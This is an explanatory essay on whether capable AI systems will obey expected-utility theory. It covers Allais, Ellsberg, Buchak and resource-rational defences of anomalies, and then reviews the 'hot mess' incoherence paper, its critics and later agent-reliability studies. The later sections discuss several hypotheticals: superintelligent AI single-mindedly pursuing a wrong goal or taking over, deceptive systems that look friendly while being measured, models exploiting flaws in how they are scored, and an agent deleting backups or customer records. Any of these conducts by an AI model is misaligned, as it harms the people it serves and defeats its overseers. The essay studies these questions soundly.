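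The effect of wording in the 600-lives problem should disappear early, because a system can catch it by restating both programs as deaths out of 600. Following the wording can also cost money, as it did for the students who picked the worse pair of bets. Conflicts between prices and choices should shrink in any system that trades, because another trader could exploit them. Allais's pattern should disappear more slowly, because it costs an agent money only if someone offers the right trades at the right moments, and even then the agent may find a way to avoid the loss.

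The view does not predict which consistent pattern a system will settle on. Always taking the safer option in Allais's two problems fits it, and so does always taking the riskier one. The view also implies little about answers to questionnaires with imaginary money, because a chatbot loses nothing by giving the typical human answer. The strongest evidence against the view would be a highly capable agent that keeps losing real resources in a way that a person could have predicted.

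## The case that some anomalies are reasonable

Savage corrected his answers to Allais's problem, but he wanted to keep his answers to Ellsberg's urn problems, even though they violated his own sure-thing principle. Ellsberg counted him among the reasonable people who reconsidered their choices in light of the axioms and stood by them, though Ellsberg added that he had been reluctant to test Savage again. A choice that survives that much reflection is hard to call an oversight. Anyone who predicts that capable AI will stop making such choices has to show that they are mistakes, not just that they violate an axiom.

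Allais, Ellsberg and the philosopher Lara Buchak argue that some anomalies express what a person cares about, in which case greater intelligence is no reason to drop them. Psychologists who study mental shortcuts make a weaker claim, that some anomalies result from shortcuts that save time and effort, and that the savings are often worth it.

### Allais's prudent person

Allais (1988) called his example "paradoxical in appearance only" in his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, and attributed the choices to a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". He objected that expected utility theory averages utilities and ignores how widely they spread around the average. Suppose one option gives a utility of 5 for sure and another gives 0 or 10 on a coin toss. An expected utility maximizer must find them equally good, but Allais thought a prudent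 person could also care about the spread.

Mongin finds two arguments in Allais's 1953 article. The first is that a very prudent person takes a guaranteed fortune when one is available, but can sensibly choose the higher average payoff when neither option guarantees anything. The second is that chances can complement one another, so the value of an 11% chance of a fortune can depend on whether the other 89% brings the same fortune or nothing. The independence axiom rules this out. Mongin doubts that many people think about complementary chances while choosing, but the second argument applies more widely because it also covers gambles in which nothing is certain.

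Allais defined a rational person as one who ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never takes a gamble that is worse at every level of prize. These conditions do not imply expected utility. Supporters of expected utility can answer that Allais simply left out the independence axiom, just as they put it in, so he also appealed to how rational people in fact choose. He surveyed people he took to be rational, mainly decision theorists and his own students, and critics have mocked the selection. Mongin concludes that the arguments about certainty and complementary chances show only that a rational person may violate expected utility, although Allais was tempted to say that some rational people must. The weaker conclusion is enough to block the step from "highly capable" to "maximizes expected utility", but it gives no reason to expect a machine to show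 Allais's pattern.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Allais's formula adds to a gamble's expected utility a term that depends on its standard deviation and its skewness, or lopsidedness. Simple versions of this idea can violate the third of Allais's own conditions. For example, if an agent subtracts half the standard deviation from the expected utility, a free ticket with a 1% chance of a utility of 100 scores about −4 (an average of 1, minus half of 9.95), so the agent would rather have nothing. Allais's successors needed a form of caution that never leads an agent to refuse such a ticket.

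### Risk-weighted expected utility

Two coffee drinkers might both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first cup but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by saying that the second cup adds less utility than the first, which is false for the second drinker. Buchak's theory separates how much people value outcomes from how they feel about risk.

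*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of a choice between a start-up and a dull, stable job with a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). Anyone who joins it is sure of at least 1, with an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, slightly more than the job's 4.

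In that sum, each extra benefit counts in proportion to the chance of getting it. Buchak replaces the chance p with r(p), where r is a risk function that represents how much a person cares about the best p-share of cases. With outcomes ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ standing for the chance of getting outcome xᵢ or something better, the score of a gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

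The risk function starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never decreases in between. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which reduces an 80% chance to a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance to 0.09. The start-up then scores 3.10, so the person takes the stable job. A bolder person might have r(p) = √p, which gives the start-up a score of 4.88, so they join it.

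For Allais's options, let the utility of nothing be 0, of $1 million be 1 and of $5 million be 2, and use r(p) = p²:

| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

A beats B and D beats C, which is the common pattern. Any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives these two choices, whereas no value does under expected utility.

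The function r(p) = p² scores a gamble as if the agent had to play it twice and keep the worse result. Playing B twice almost doubles the small risk of ending with nothing, so B scores just below A.

The squaring function does not produce the anomaly in every version of the problem. In the common-ratio version, both chances of winning shrink by the same factor, for example from 100% and 90% to 10% and 9%. After squaring, both scores still shrink by a common factor, so the preference cannot flip, though it can with a risk function of a different shape.

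Expected utility also fits badly with ordinary caution over small sums. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximizer who, at any level of wealth, would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 must also refuse a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win any amount, however large. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally also refuses the small bet, but accepts the large one if the prize is more than $3,000.

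Buchak offers this as an account of rational choice. She argues that people with the Allais preferences have steady values and reason consistently toward them. Everyone has to decide how much the worse cases matter compared with the better ones, and expected utility maximizers make that decision by weighting cases in proportion to their probability. She also proved that anyone whose preferences obey a weaker set of axioms chooses as if using one utility function, one set of probabilities and one risk function, so an observer can work out all three from the person's choices. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory.

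### Objections to the theory

Some defenders of expected utility say it can accommodate the Allais choices, because getting nothing after refusing a sure million brings regret and is therefore a worse outcome than getting nothing when nothing was guaranteed. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the choices no longer contradict the theory. But it is hard to say when splitting an outcome in two is justified. If theorists can do it whenever choices look inconsistent, no choices can violate the theory, and the prediction that capable AI will obey it rules nothing out.

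A more technical objection concerns the theory's best-known success, its explanation of the Allais pattern. People want money for what it brings, so a prize of $1 million is itself a gamble over how their life might go. Treating prizes as gambles makes no difference to an expected utility maximizer, but it changes how Buchak's theory scores the options. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) replaced the three Allais prizes with bell curves of possible utilities centered on 0, 1 and 2. When the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function that raises p to a fixed power gave the Allais pattern. Some did at a spread of 0.1, but a spread that small would require a person to be absurdly certain that the million would improve their life.

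Buchak gave two answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). First, she made $5 million worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million and used lopsided curves, in which a million makes a bad life rare but still possible. With r(p) = p², the pattern then came back at spreads of up to 0.17. Second, she argued that people who hear Allais's problem take the prizes at face value, as they accept the setup of any thought experiment. *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2019) raised technical and philosophical problems with both answers. The appeal to thought experiments seems the more natural of the two, but Buchak grants that the usual reasoning would be misapplied if people really faced the complicated version. Her theory makes the Allais choices reasonable for idealized prizes, but it is less clear that it does so for money.

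The philosopher James Joyce thinks the Allais choices come from two bad habits, weighing losses more heavily than gains and letting the description of a problem decide what counts as a loss. Buchak agrees that these habits are irrational and that they explain some people's choices. She cites a small study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of its 38 participants chose as Allais predicted, and seven of those explained both choices. Of these seven, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's account, and three gave a mixture. So the same pattern of choice seems to be a considered preference for some people and a framing effect for others.

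The most widely discussed worry is that a clever trader could lead people who break independence into a sure loss. Buchak replies that they can avoid this because they judge each bet together with the bets they hold and expect to be offered. On this view, someone with r(p) = p² who expects to face a thousand of the $100-or-$110 coin tosses would refuse any one of them alone, but the thousand together score about +$3,100, so they should take them all. An agent that makes thousands of small, unrelated decisions and judges them together will therefore look much like an expected utility maximizer. It will show its caution mainly in rare, large gambles, or in risks that all go wrong at once.

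Another drawback is that such an agent may refuse free information. Suppose the person in the table, who prefers A to B, can learn before choosing whether the winning ticket in Savage's lottery is one of the first eleven. If it is not, they get $1 million either way. If it is, they must choose between a sure $1 million, which scores 1, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores 1.65, so they will gamble. Accepting the information therefore gives them the same chances as option B, which they like less than A. Unless they can commit to A in advance, they will ask not to be told. Buchak has defended such refusals, arguing that a cautious person can reasonably weigh the risk that evidence will lead to a worse result. The agent has done nothing wrong by its own standards, but developers who see a system turn away useful data may well decide to retrain it.

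Buchak's theory also takes more computation to use. An expected utility maximizer can calculate the value of an uncertain prospect once and reuse it wherever that prospect appears, but a risk-weighted agent cannot, because the value of a part depends on the whole gamble. The philosopher Rachael Briggs objected to the loss of this shortcut. Buchak thinks the extra detail better captures what matters in a decision, though she acknowledges in a reply to Briggs and Richard Pettigrew that their arguments reveal some drawbacks of her theory. For a machine with limited computation, avoiding this extra computation may be a better reason to maximize expected utility than any argument about rationality.

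### Ellsberg's defense and the worst case

Ellsberg imagined an argument between a cautious person and a supporter of Savage. The cautious person has a best estimate of the probabilities but doesn't trust it, so they also consider how badly each option might turn out if the estimate is wrong. The supporter objects that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities: "Stop asking irrelevant questions and whining about how little you really know." The cautious person replies that this rule steers them toward options whose value depends little on which estimate is right, and that they give up little if their best guess is correct. Ellsberg pointed out that someone who follows the rule isn't erratic or intransitive and doesn't choose options that are worse in every case. He saw no obvious reason to think they would do worse in the long run.

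The simplest theory of this kind is maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. The agent considers every set of probabilities it thinks possible, works out a bet's expected utility under each, and judges the bet by the lowest. In Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, suppose winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. A bet on red is worth 1/3 whatever the mix. A bet on black could be worth anything from 0 to 2/3, so the agent values it at 0 and bets on red. A bet on red or yellow is worth only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, while a bet on black or yellow is always worth 2/3, so the agent bets on black or yellow. Most people make the same choices.

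Judging everything by the worst case is too gloomy for most purposes. If an urn of 100 balls might contain no red ones, a maxmin agent would rather bet on red from another urn that contains a single red ball. Ellsberg found that many people still preferred the known urn when it had 49 red balls and 51 black, but that they switched at some point as the odds worsened. His own rule therefore mixes the two considerations:

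score = ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility thought possible)

Here ρ is the agent's confidence in its best estimate, from 0 to 1. Ellsberg gave the prize a utility of 6 and took equal numbers of black and yellow balls as the best estimate. The bet on red is worth 2 at any ρ, while the bet on black is worth 0.5 when ρ is 1/4 and 1.5 when ρ is 3/4. As ρ approaches 1, the agent's choices come to satisfy Savage's axioms.

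On this account, the anomaly fades with evidence. Drawing two hundred balls from the urn would give even a poor reasoner plenty of reason to trust an even split, but better reasoning alone would not. Ellsberg also saw that his rule favors familiar courses of action over new ones, because people usually know less about how new ones will turn out. He thought this would recommend the rule to some readers and discredit it with others. He admitted that the case for it was not uniquely compelling and that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts, but he found the arguments against it no more compelling.

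### Shortcuts that save computation

None of these defenses mentions the cost of thinking. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths start from it in their 2020 paper *Resource-rational analysis*. They ask which procedure a mind should run, given the hardware it has, and their answer is the one with the highest value of

(expected utility of the resulting choice) − (expected cost of the time and computation used)

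A procedure can be the best available by this measure and still produce choices that break the axioms. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues applied this idea to anchoring, the habit of starting from a convenient number and adjusting it too little. They argued that stopping the adjustment early can be the best use of limited time. Anchoring is also the leading explanation of why people overprice long shots.

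For example, suppose a bet with a top prize of $16 is worth $4 to someone, who estimates its value by starting at $16 and adjusting downward. Each step of thought halves the remaining error, and each dollar of error costs 10 cents on average. The first step cuts the error from $12 to $6, which saves 60 cents. The second saves 30 cents, and the third would save 15. If the effort of each step costs 20 cents, the person should stop after two steps and name a price of $7. If it costs 2 cents, they should take five steps and name a price of about $4.38.

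If the person with the cheaper steps faces a much more complicated bet, in which each step takes ten times as much work, a step costs 20 cents again. If the error also starts at the same size, the best stopping point is again $3 too high. More computing power therefore shrinks this kind of anomaly on a fixed problem, but not on problems that grow harder at the same rate. People tend to give more capable systems harder problems, so a model could look almost perfectly consistent on textbook questions and still be inconsistent when it plans a company's year. Its errors need not resemble human ones, because the shortcuts that suit a computer depend on which operations take a computer the most work.

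The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further. He judges a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where people use it, and gives little weight to whether it obeys the axioms. In 2006, he, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles without combining prizes and probabilities. When the gambles offer gains, a person first compares the worst outcomes and picks the gamble with the better one if the difference is at least a tenth of the top prize. Otherwise, they pick the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely, if the chances differ by at least ten percentage points. If neither difference is large enough, they pick the gamble with the bigger top prize.

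In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are $1 million for A and nothing for B. The difference is well over a tenth of the $5 million top prize, so a person following the rule picks A. In the second choice, the worst outcome is nothing for both options, and its chances, 89% and 90%, are too close to decide between them. The person therefore compares the top prizes and picks D, without multiplying a probability by a utility in either choice.

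Simple rules can also be more accurate than complicated ones. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein simulated people judging which of two German cities was larger. A rule that used only the best clue that distinguished the two cities matched or beat multiple regression, although it ignored most of the information. Methods that estimate many weights from a few examples tend to fit chance patterns in those examples. More computation does not fix this, because the problem is too little data. A capable system with only a few observations of an unfamiliar situation may still do best with a crude rule, and such a rule may sometimes break an axiom.

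### Which anomalies have defenders

Gigerenzer and the resource-rational school defend the procedures people use to make choices. They can excuse almost any anomaly that comes from a good shortcut, including a circular preference, unless checking the answer would take almost no effort. Allais, Ellsberg and Buchak defend the choices themselves, and their defense applies no matter how much computation an agent has.

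Almost nobody defends framing effects as considered preferences. Buchak and Joyce disagree about the Allais choices, but both call it irrational to let a description decide what counts as a loss. In the 600-lives problem, a person who chooses differently when the question mentions deaths would have to explain why the same 400 deaths matter more in one wording than in the other. The only reasonable defense is that a speaker's wording can be a hint about the facts, so the two versions may give the listener different information. Choices that depend on which option comes first are no easier to defend, nor are most cases in which people price one bet higher and choose the other. Circular preferences also have few defenders, and Buchak notes that people tend to abandon them on reflection, while they often keep the Allais choices after hearing the case against them.

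A capable system should therefore stop showing framing and order effects, at least where it can easily compare two versions of the same question. It need not lose the Allais and Ellsberg patterns, however capable it becomes. If it keeps them for the reasons their defenders give, a single risk function should fit its choices across many gambles, and its dislike of vague odds should weaken as it gathers evidence.

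## The case that more capable systems are less coherent

Both views so far assume that a very capable agent has stable aims, and disagree only about whether its choices between gambles will fit expected utility theory. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who helped invent the diffusion models that many image generators use, suspects that greater intelligence makes aims less stable. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) hypothesizes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

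Sohl-Dickstein was questioning one step in a common argument about AI risk, which holds that a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it so single-mindedly that it might take over the world. That step requires the machine to be "supercoherent", or much more coherent in its behavior than any person or human institution. He was writing about coherent goals, not choices between lottery tickets. But an agent that builds a wall one day and tears it down the next wastes resources, like one that rides Yudkowsky's taxi loop. If capable agents behave like that, the prediction that they will lose their anomalies is also doubtful.

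He doubted this partly because people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. His other reason was that language models are almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own when they do something unexpected. Usually, he wrote, they are doing something badly thought out that would have come out differently with another prompt or random seed.

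### Fourteen scientists and sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 people he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working toward one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a hot mess that undermines itself. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

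One group ranked living creatures, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and a second group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. At the same estimated intelligence, the second group ranked AI models as far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, because it preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it.

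This is weak evidence, and he called it a pilot study. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been answering the same question. He also pointed out that people may rank clever entities as incoherent because they can't follow their behavior. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and look less so only because we understand a smaller share of their actions. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 review, found his arguments reasonable and made in good faith, but not strong enough to support his conclusions.

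The three wordings also measure different things. A commenter on LessWrong later noted that the first two favor anything with one simple goal, so a thermostat counts as more coherent than Google. The third is about whether an agent's parts work against each other. Someone who runs a bakery, sings in a choir and restores motorcycles, all competently, looks incoherent by the first wording but coherent by the third. Smarter entities unsurprisingly pursue more, and more varied, things.

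Even if the rankings are right, a less coherent agent may still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein raised this point himself and suggested multiplying an entity's total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an animal with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it puts 9 units of effort into its goals, while a person with a capability of 100 who applies half puts in 50. Another commenter argued that orcas have much more to fear from people than from nematodes, even if nematodes are more coherent.

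### How rare optimizers are

In the 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein also gave a general reason to expect incoherence. Acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint on a system, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) put this idea in more mathematical form. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the paper with members of the company's fellowship program and others.

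A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. A language model is one, because each word it writes depends on the text so far. Some dynamical systems are also optimizers, meaning they move toward lower values of one fixed quantity, as water running down a valley loses height. A planet in orbit is not an optimizer, because it keeps returning to where it started, and no quantity can keep falling all the way around a loop. (For the same reason, no ranking of cities fits the taxi rides.) According to Hägele and colleagues, optimizers of a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half. They add that making a model act as an optimizer gets harder as it gains abilities,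 because there are more states and actions to constrain.

RobertM (2026) answered this argument in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by quoting Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among dynamical systems, so by the same argument nobody should expect a language model to write a sentence. But developers don't pick systems at random, and their training pushes hard toward useful behavior.

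Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude was correct and that this was his point. He argued that nearly every desirable property of a dynamical system is rare, so people have to work for all of them. This defense leaves the argument much weaker, because developers can work for a rare property and get it, as they did with grammatical English. They are now working on agents that stay on course through long tasks, and the length of the tasks those agents complete has grown quickly so far. The argument still implies that nobody should assume training will produce a good optimizer before it produces one aimed at the right target. Hägele and colleagues tried to investigate experimentally which comes first.

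### Bias, variance and their shares

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its average answer may be off target, which statisticians call bias, and its individual answers may scatter around that average, which they call variance. If error is the average squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is then variance divided by error, a number between 0 and 1. For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across questions by the total error, so a question that the model always gets right has no effect on the score.

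A model with a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 has an error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A model with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06 has an error of 0.08 and an error-incoherence of 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The second model has a fifth of the error and less variance, but three times the error-incoherence, because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, regardless of how much error there is.

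Hägele and colleagues got variance by asking trained models the same question repeatedly, whereas in statistics textbooks it usually comes from retraining a model on different data. The answers varied because language models choose their words partly at random, and because the researchers changed the solved examples placed before each multiple-choice question. They took three answers with each of ten sets of examples, or 30 per question. Across the experiments, they generally collected at least 30.

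They ran the work in the summer of 2025 on what were then leading reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose models come in several sizes. Much stronger models have come out since. The tasks were:

| Task | What the model does | How the researchers measure error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | answers hard multiple-choice science questions | distance from the correct option |
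| MMLU | answers multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | distance from the correct option |
| SWE-bench | fixes reported faults in real software, using tools | share of the automatic tests that the repaired code fails |
| Safety questions | answers questions about, for example, its own survival or changes to its goals | distance from the intended option |
| Safety questions without options | answers in its own words | no target, so only the spread of the answers |
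| Synthetic optimizer | small models, which the researchers trained themselves, imitate a search for the lowest point of a surface | distance from the lowest point |

On the multiple-choice tests, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave a probability for each option instead of picking one, so their answers could reflect uncertainty without changing from one attempt to the next. The paper's main figures use a measure of distance between probabilities that differs slightly from squared distance, but the overall results were the same across several versions of the calculation.

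### What the experiments found

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and kind of task. The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of words, o4-mini had higher error-incoherence at low action counts, but o3-mini's rose faster as the number of actions grew. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at each length, although the larger ones got more answers right. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to one question about being disconnected.

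The effect of model size was mixed. The researchers gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better on every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest group it stayed level or rose, in a trend the researchers call noisy. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while variance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the error drops by two thirds, from 0.60 to 0.20, but the share due to variance rises from a third to a half.

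The synthetic task was meant to test whether models learn the right target before they learn to reach it steadily. In each problem, a hand-written program descended a bowl-shaped surface in steps of equal length. The surface curved fifty times more sharply in one direction than in another. The researchers trained small language models on these paths, written out as digits, and then had each model generate its own path, using each predicted step as the next starting point. Larger models ended up closer to the bottom. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models seem to have learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to keep a steady course. Error-incoherence rose with every step along each path, except that the smaller models went off course at some point and stalled, which stopped their variance from growing.

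Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which limits how long a model may think. Larger budgets made every model except Sonnet 4 slightly less error-incoherent, but natural variation in reasoning length had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. When a model happened to reason for longer than its own median on a question, its errors were far more scattered than on its shorter attempts at the same question, though its accuracy was about the same.

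Averaging several answers worked better. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. If the second model in the worked example behaved the same way, averaging four answers would cut its variance from 0.06 to 0.015 and its error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43, and averaging 32 would bring its error-incoherence below 0.09. But an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

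Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to fail as industrial machinery does, through unpredictable accidents, than by steadily pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. In a blog post about the paper, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They made an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake, because they expected the bias from a wrong training objective to dominate as the rest of the error shrinks toward zero. This exception is large because a poorly specified objective is one of the main ways in which people expect AI to go wrong. They therefore argued for more work on bad objectives and on systems that exploit flaws in how their trainers score them.

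### What the measure leaves out

RobertM's main complaint was that the paper uses the everyday word "incoherence" for a technical quantity, then draws conclusions that fit only the everyday meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. That score would not make the model any less able to pursue a goal its users would hate.

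Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model pursued that nobody had trained into it would differ between copies and soon change. That follows only if the few remaining errors are cases of pursuing the wrong goal, but the errors in most of these experiments were wrong answers to exam questions and faults in repaired code.

A simple case shows how far the measure can drift from ordinary usage. Suppose the correct option is A, and a model that gets the question wrong always picks B. Write a response of A as 1 for A and 0 for everything else, a response of B likewise, and use squared distances:

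| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

As the model improves, its error-incoherence climbs from 0 to 0.9, even though it always makes the same mistake. On this question, the score equals the model's accuracy. Across a whole test it may not, because a question stops counting once the model always answers it correctly, and the remaining questions may all be ones it always gets wrong. That could be why error-incoherence fell on the easy questions as models got larger.

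Another commenter objected that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move a third of the time, and a careless reader of the paper might call that player incoherent. The paper mostly avoids this problem by using tasks with one right answer, but as a result its measure can't cover many of the situations where people worry about AI, such as negotiation or competition.

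One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion that the name had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The same author said the paper had not studied how few errors a model makes or how closely the errors within a single run agree with each other. Agreement within a run matters for safety. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space. On one run the agent decides that the backups are the problem and spends six hours methodically deleting them, and on another it does the same to the customer records. Its errors have high variance between runs, but each run coherently pursues a bad plan, and a single such run is enough for the company to lose data.

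The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract on the conference website uses "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also apologized for the blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, and revised it to say throughout that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance. The revised paper's conclusion still predicts failures "that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal", which is a claim about goal coherence.

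### Size, difficulty and inability

Critics also disputed how strong the evidence on model size is. RobertM thought the results mostly showed the opposite trend, with error-incoherence flat or falling as models grow. In the paper's additional results for Google's Gemma 3 family, whose four models range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence falls with size on four of five groups of questions and rises slightly on the hardest. RobertM thought the remaining upward slopes, for Qwen3, looked like noise.

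Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that error-incoherence rises robustly with intelligence in two of the three main settings. One of those is the 2023 survey, which the paper reuses as evidence and which records the opinions of eleven people. The other is the synthetic optimizer, a set of small models that minimize bowl-shaped mathematical functions. Only the third setting tested language models on real questions, and its results were mixed. The critic has the better case on this point, and the revised blog post reports "an inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence. This leaves intact the paper's more modest claim that making models larger does not reliably make their errors more consistent.

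The result on reasoning length is more robust, but its meaning is less clear. Models reason for longer about harder questions, and mistakes on harder questions can be expected to vary more. The paper acknowledges this, and compares long and short attempts at the same question partly to address it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, offers an explanation that this comparison doesn't rule out. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two of the options look right, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the question, whichever model answered.

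Sohl-Dickstein's forecast may hold even if longer reasoning isn't the cause. He argued that smarter models will take on longer tasks, so their errors will be more scattered. But a strong model may quickly finish a task that takes a weak one a long time, and on questions that were easy for the largest Qwen3 model, larger models' errors were less scattered. So error-incoherence should rise over time if people give AI harder work faster than AI improves, and fall if they don't.

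The most serious objection to the paper's conclusion about risk concerns bias, the other part of the error. Hägele and colleagues introduce bias as the mark of a misaligned system, one that consistently does what its makers did not want. RobertM pointed out that a system can also be consistently wrong because it is not good enough, like a student who always forgets to carry the one. The small models that stalled on the way down the bowl did not stall because they had a different goal.

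According to the paper, the training objectives behind its tasks were not meaningfully wrong. The bias it measured is therefore mostly inability, and the fact that it shrinks faster than variance reveals little about how often a powerful system would pursue a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein did not accept the distinction as RobertM had worded it, and asked whether "intention" was the word RobertM wanted. He defended the small models by arguing that progress in AI has relied on finding trends in simple systems that continue to hold in large ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. That is a fair reason to measure simple systems, but the trend measured here is still mostly about inability rather than wrong goals.

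RobertM also said the paper assumes away AI systems that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein replied that deceptive behavior would count as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM told another commenter that deceptive systems look friendly, and "incoherent" in the paper's sense, while anyone is measuring them. Sohl-Dickstein had made a similar point in a 2023 essay, writing that an incoherent AI would be visibly incoherent at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent one might cooperate until its goals diverged from ours.

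One commenter defended the paper as a welcome first attempt to measure whether much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, and as extremely weak evidence that it will. This assessment seems about right.

### Later tests

Other work in 2026 has examined whether AI agents fail the same way each time, and several results support the idea that scatter accumulates over long tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks across 11 families of leading models. Successful runs tended to use tools in a similar order, while failing runs drifted from that order gradually rather than through a single early mistake. Hägele and colleagues had proposed, but not tested, that variance builds up in this way unless something corrects it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it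 on the next, and that reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Much of the variation it measured was in the order of the agents' actions, and the kinds of action they chose varied less.

Studies that made the agents' environments harder reached conflicting results. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made some of the agents' requests to online services fail at random. When the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it solved every time fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, solving 56.5% of tasks on all three attempts, but the gap between its two shares still grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. Because the failures were random, though, even a perfectly consistent agent's results would vary between attempts.

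*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points the other way. It compares tasks containing hazards with clean versions of the same tasks, over 202,290 runs by 16 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones in at least one of four attempts. All 13 models that ran four times on each task lost more tasks by failing every attempt than by failing only some, so the hazards mostly turned success into consistent failure. Consistent failure is not quite the same as bias, because an agent can fail four times in four different ways. The five strongest models also lost almost twice as many percentage points as the five weakest, so doing well on clean tasks gave little protection against hazards.

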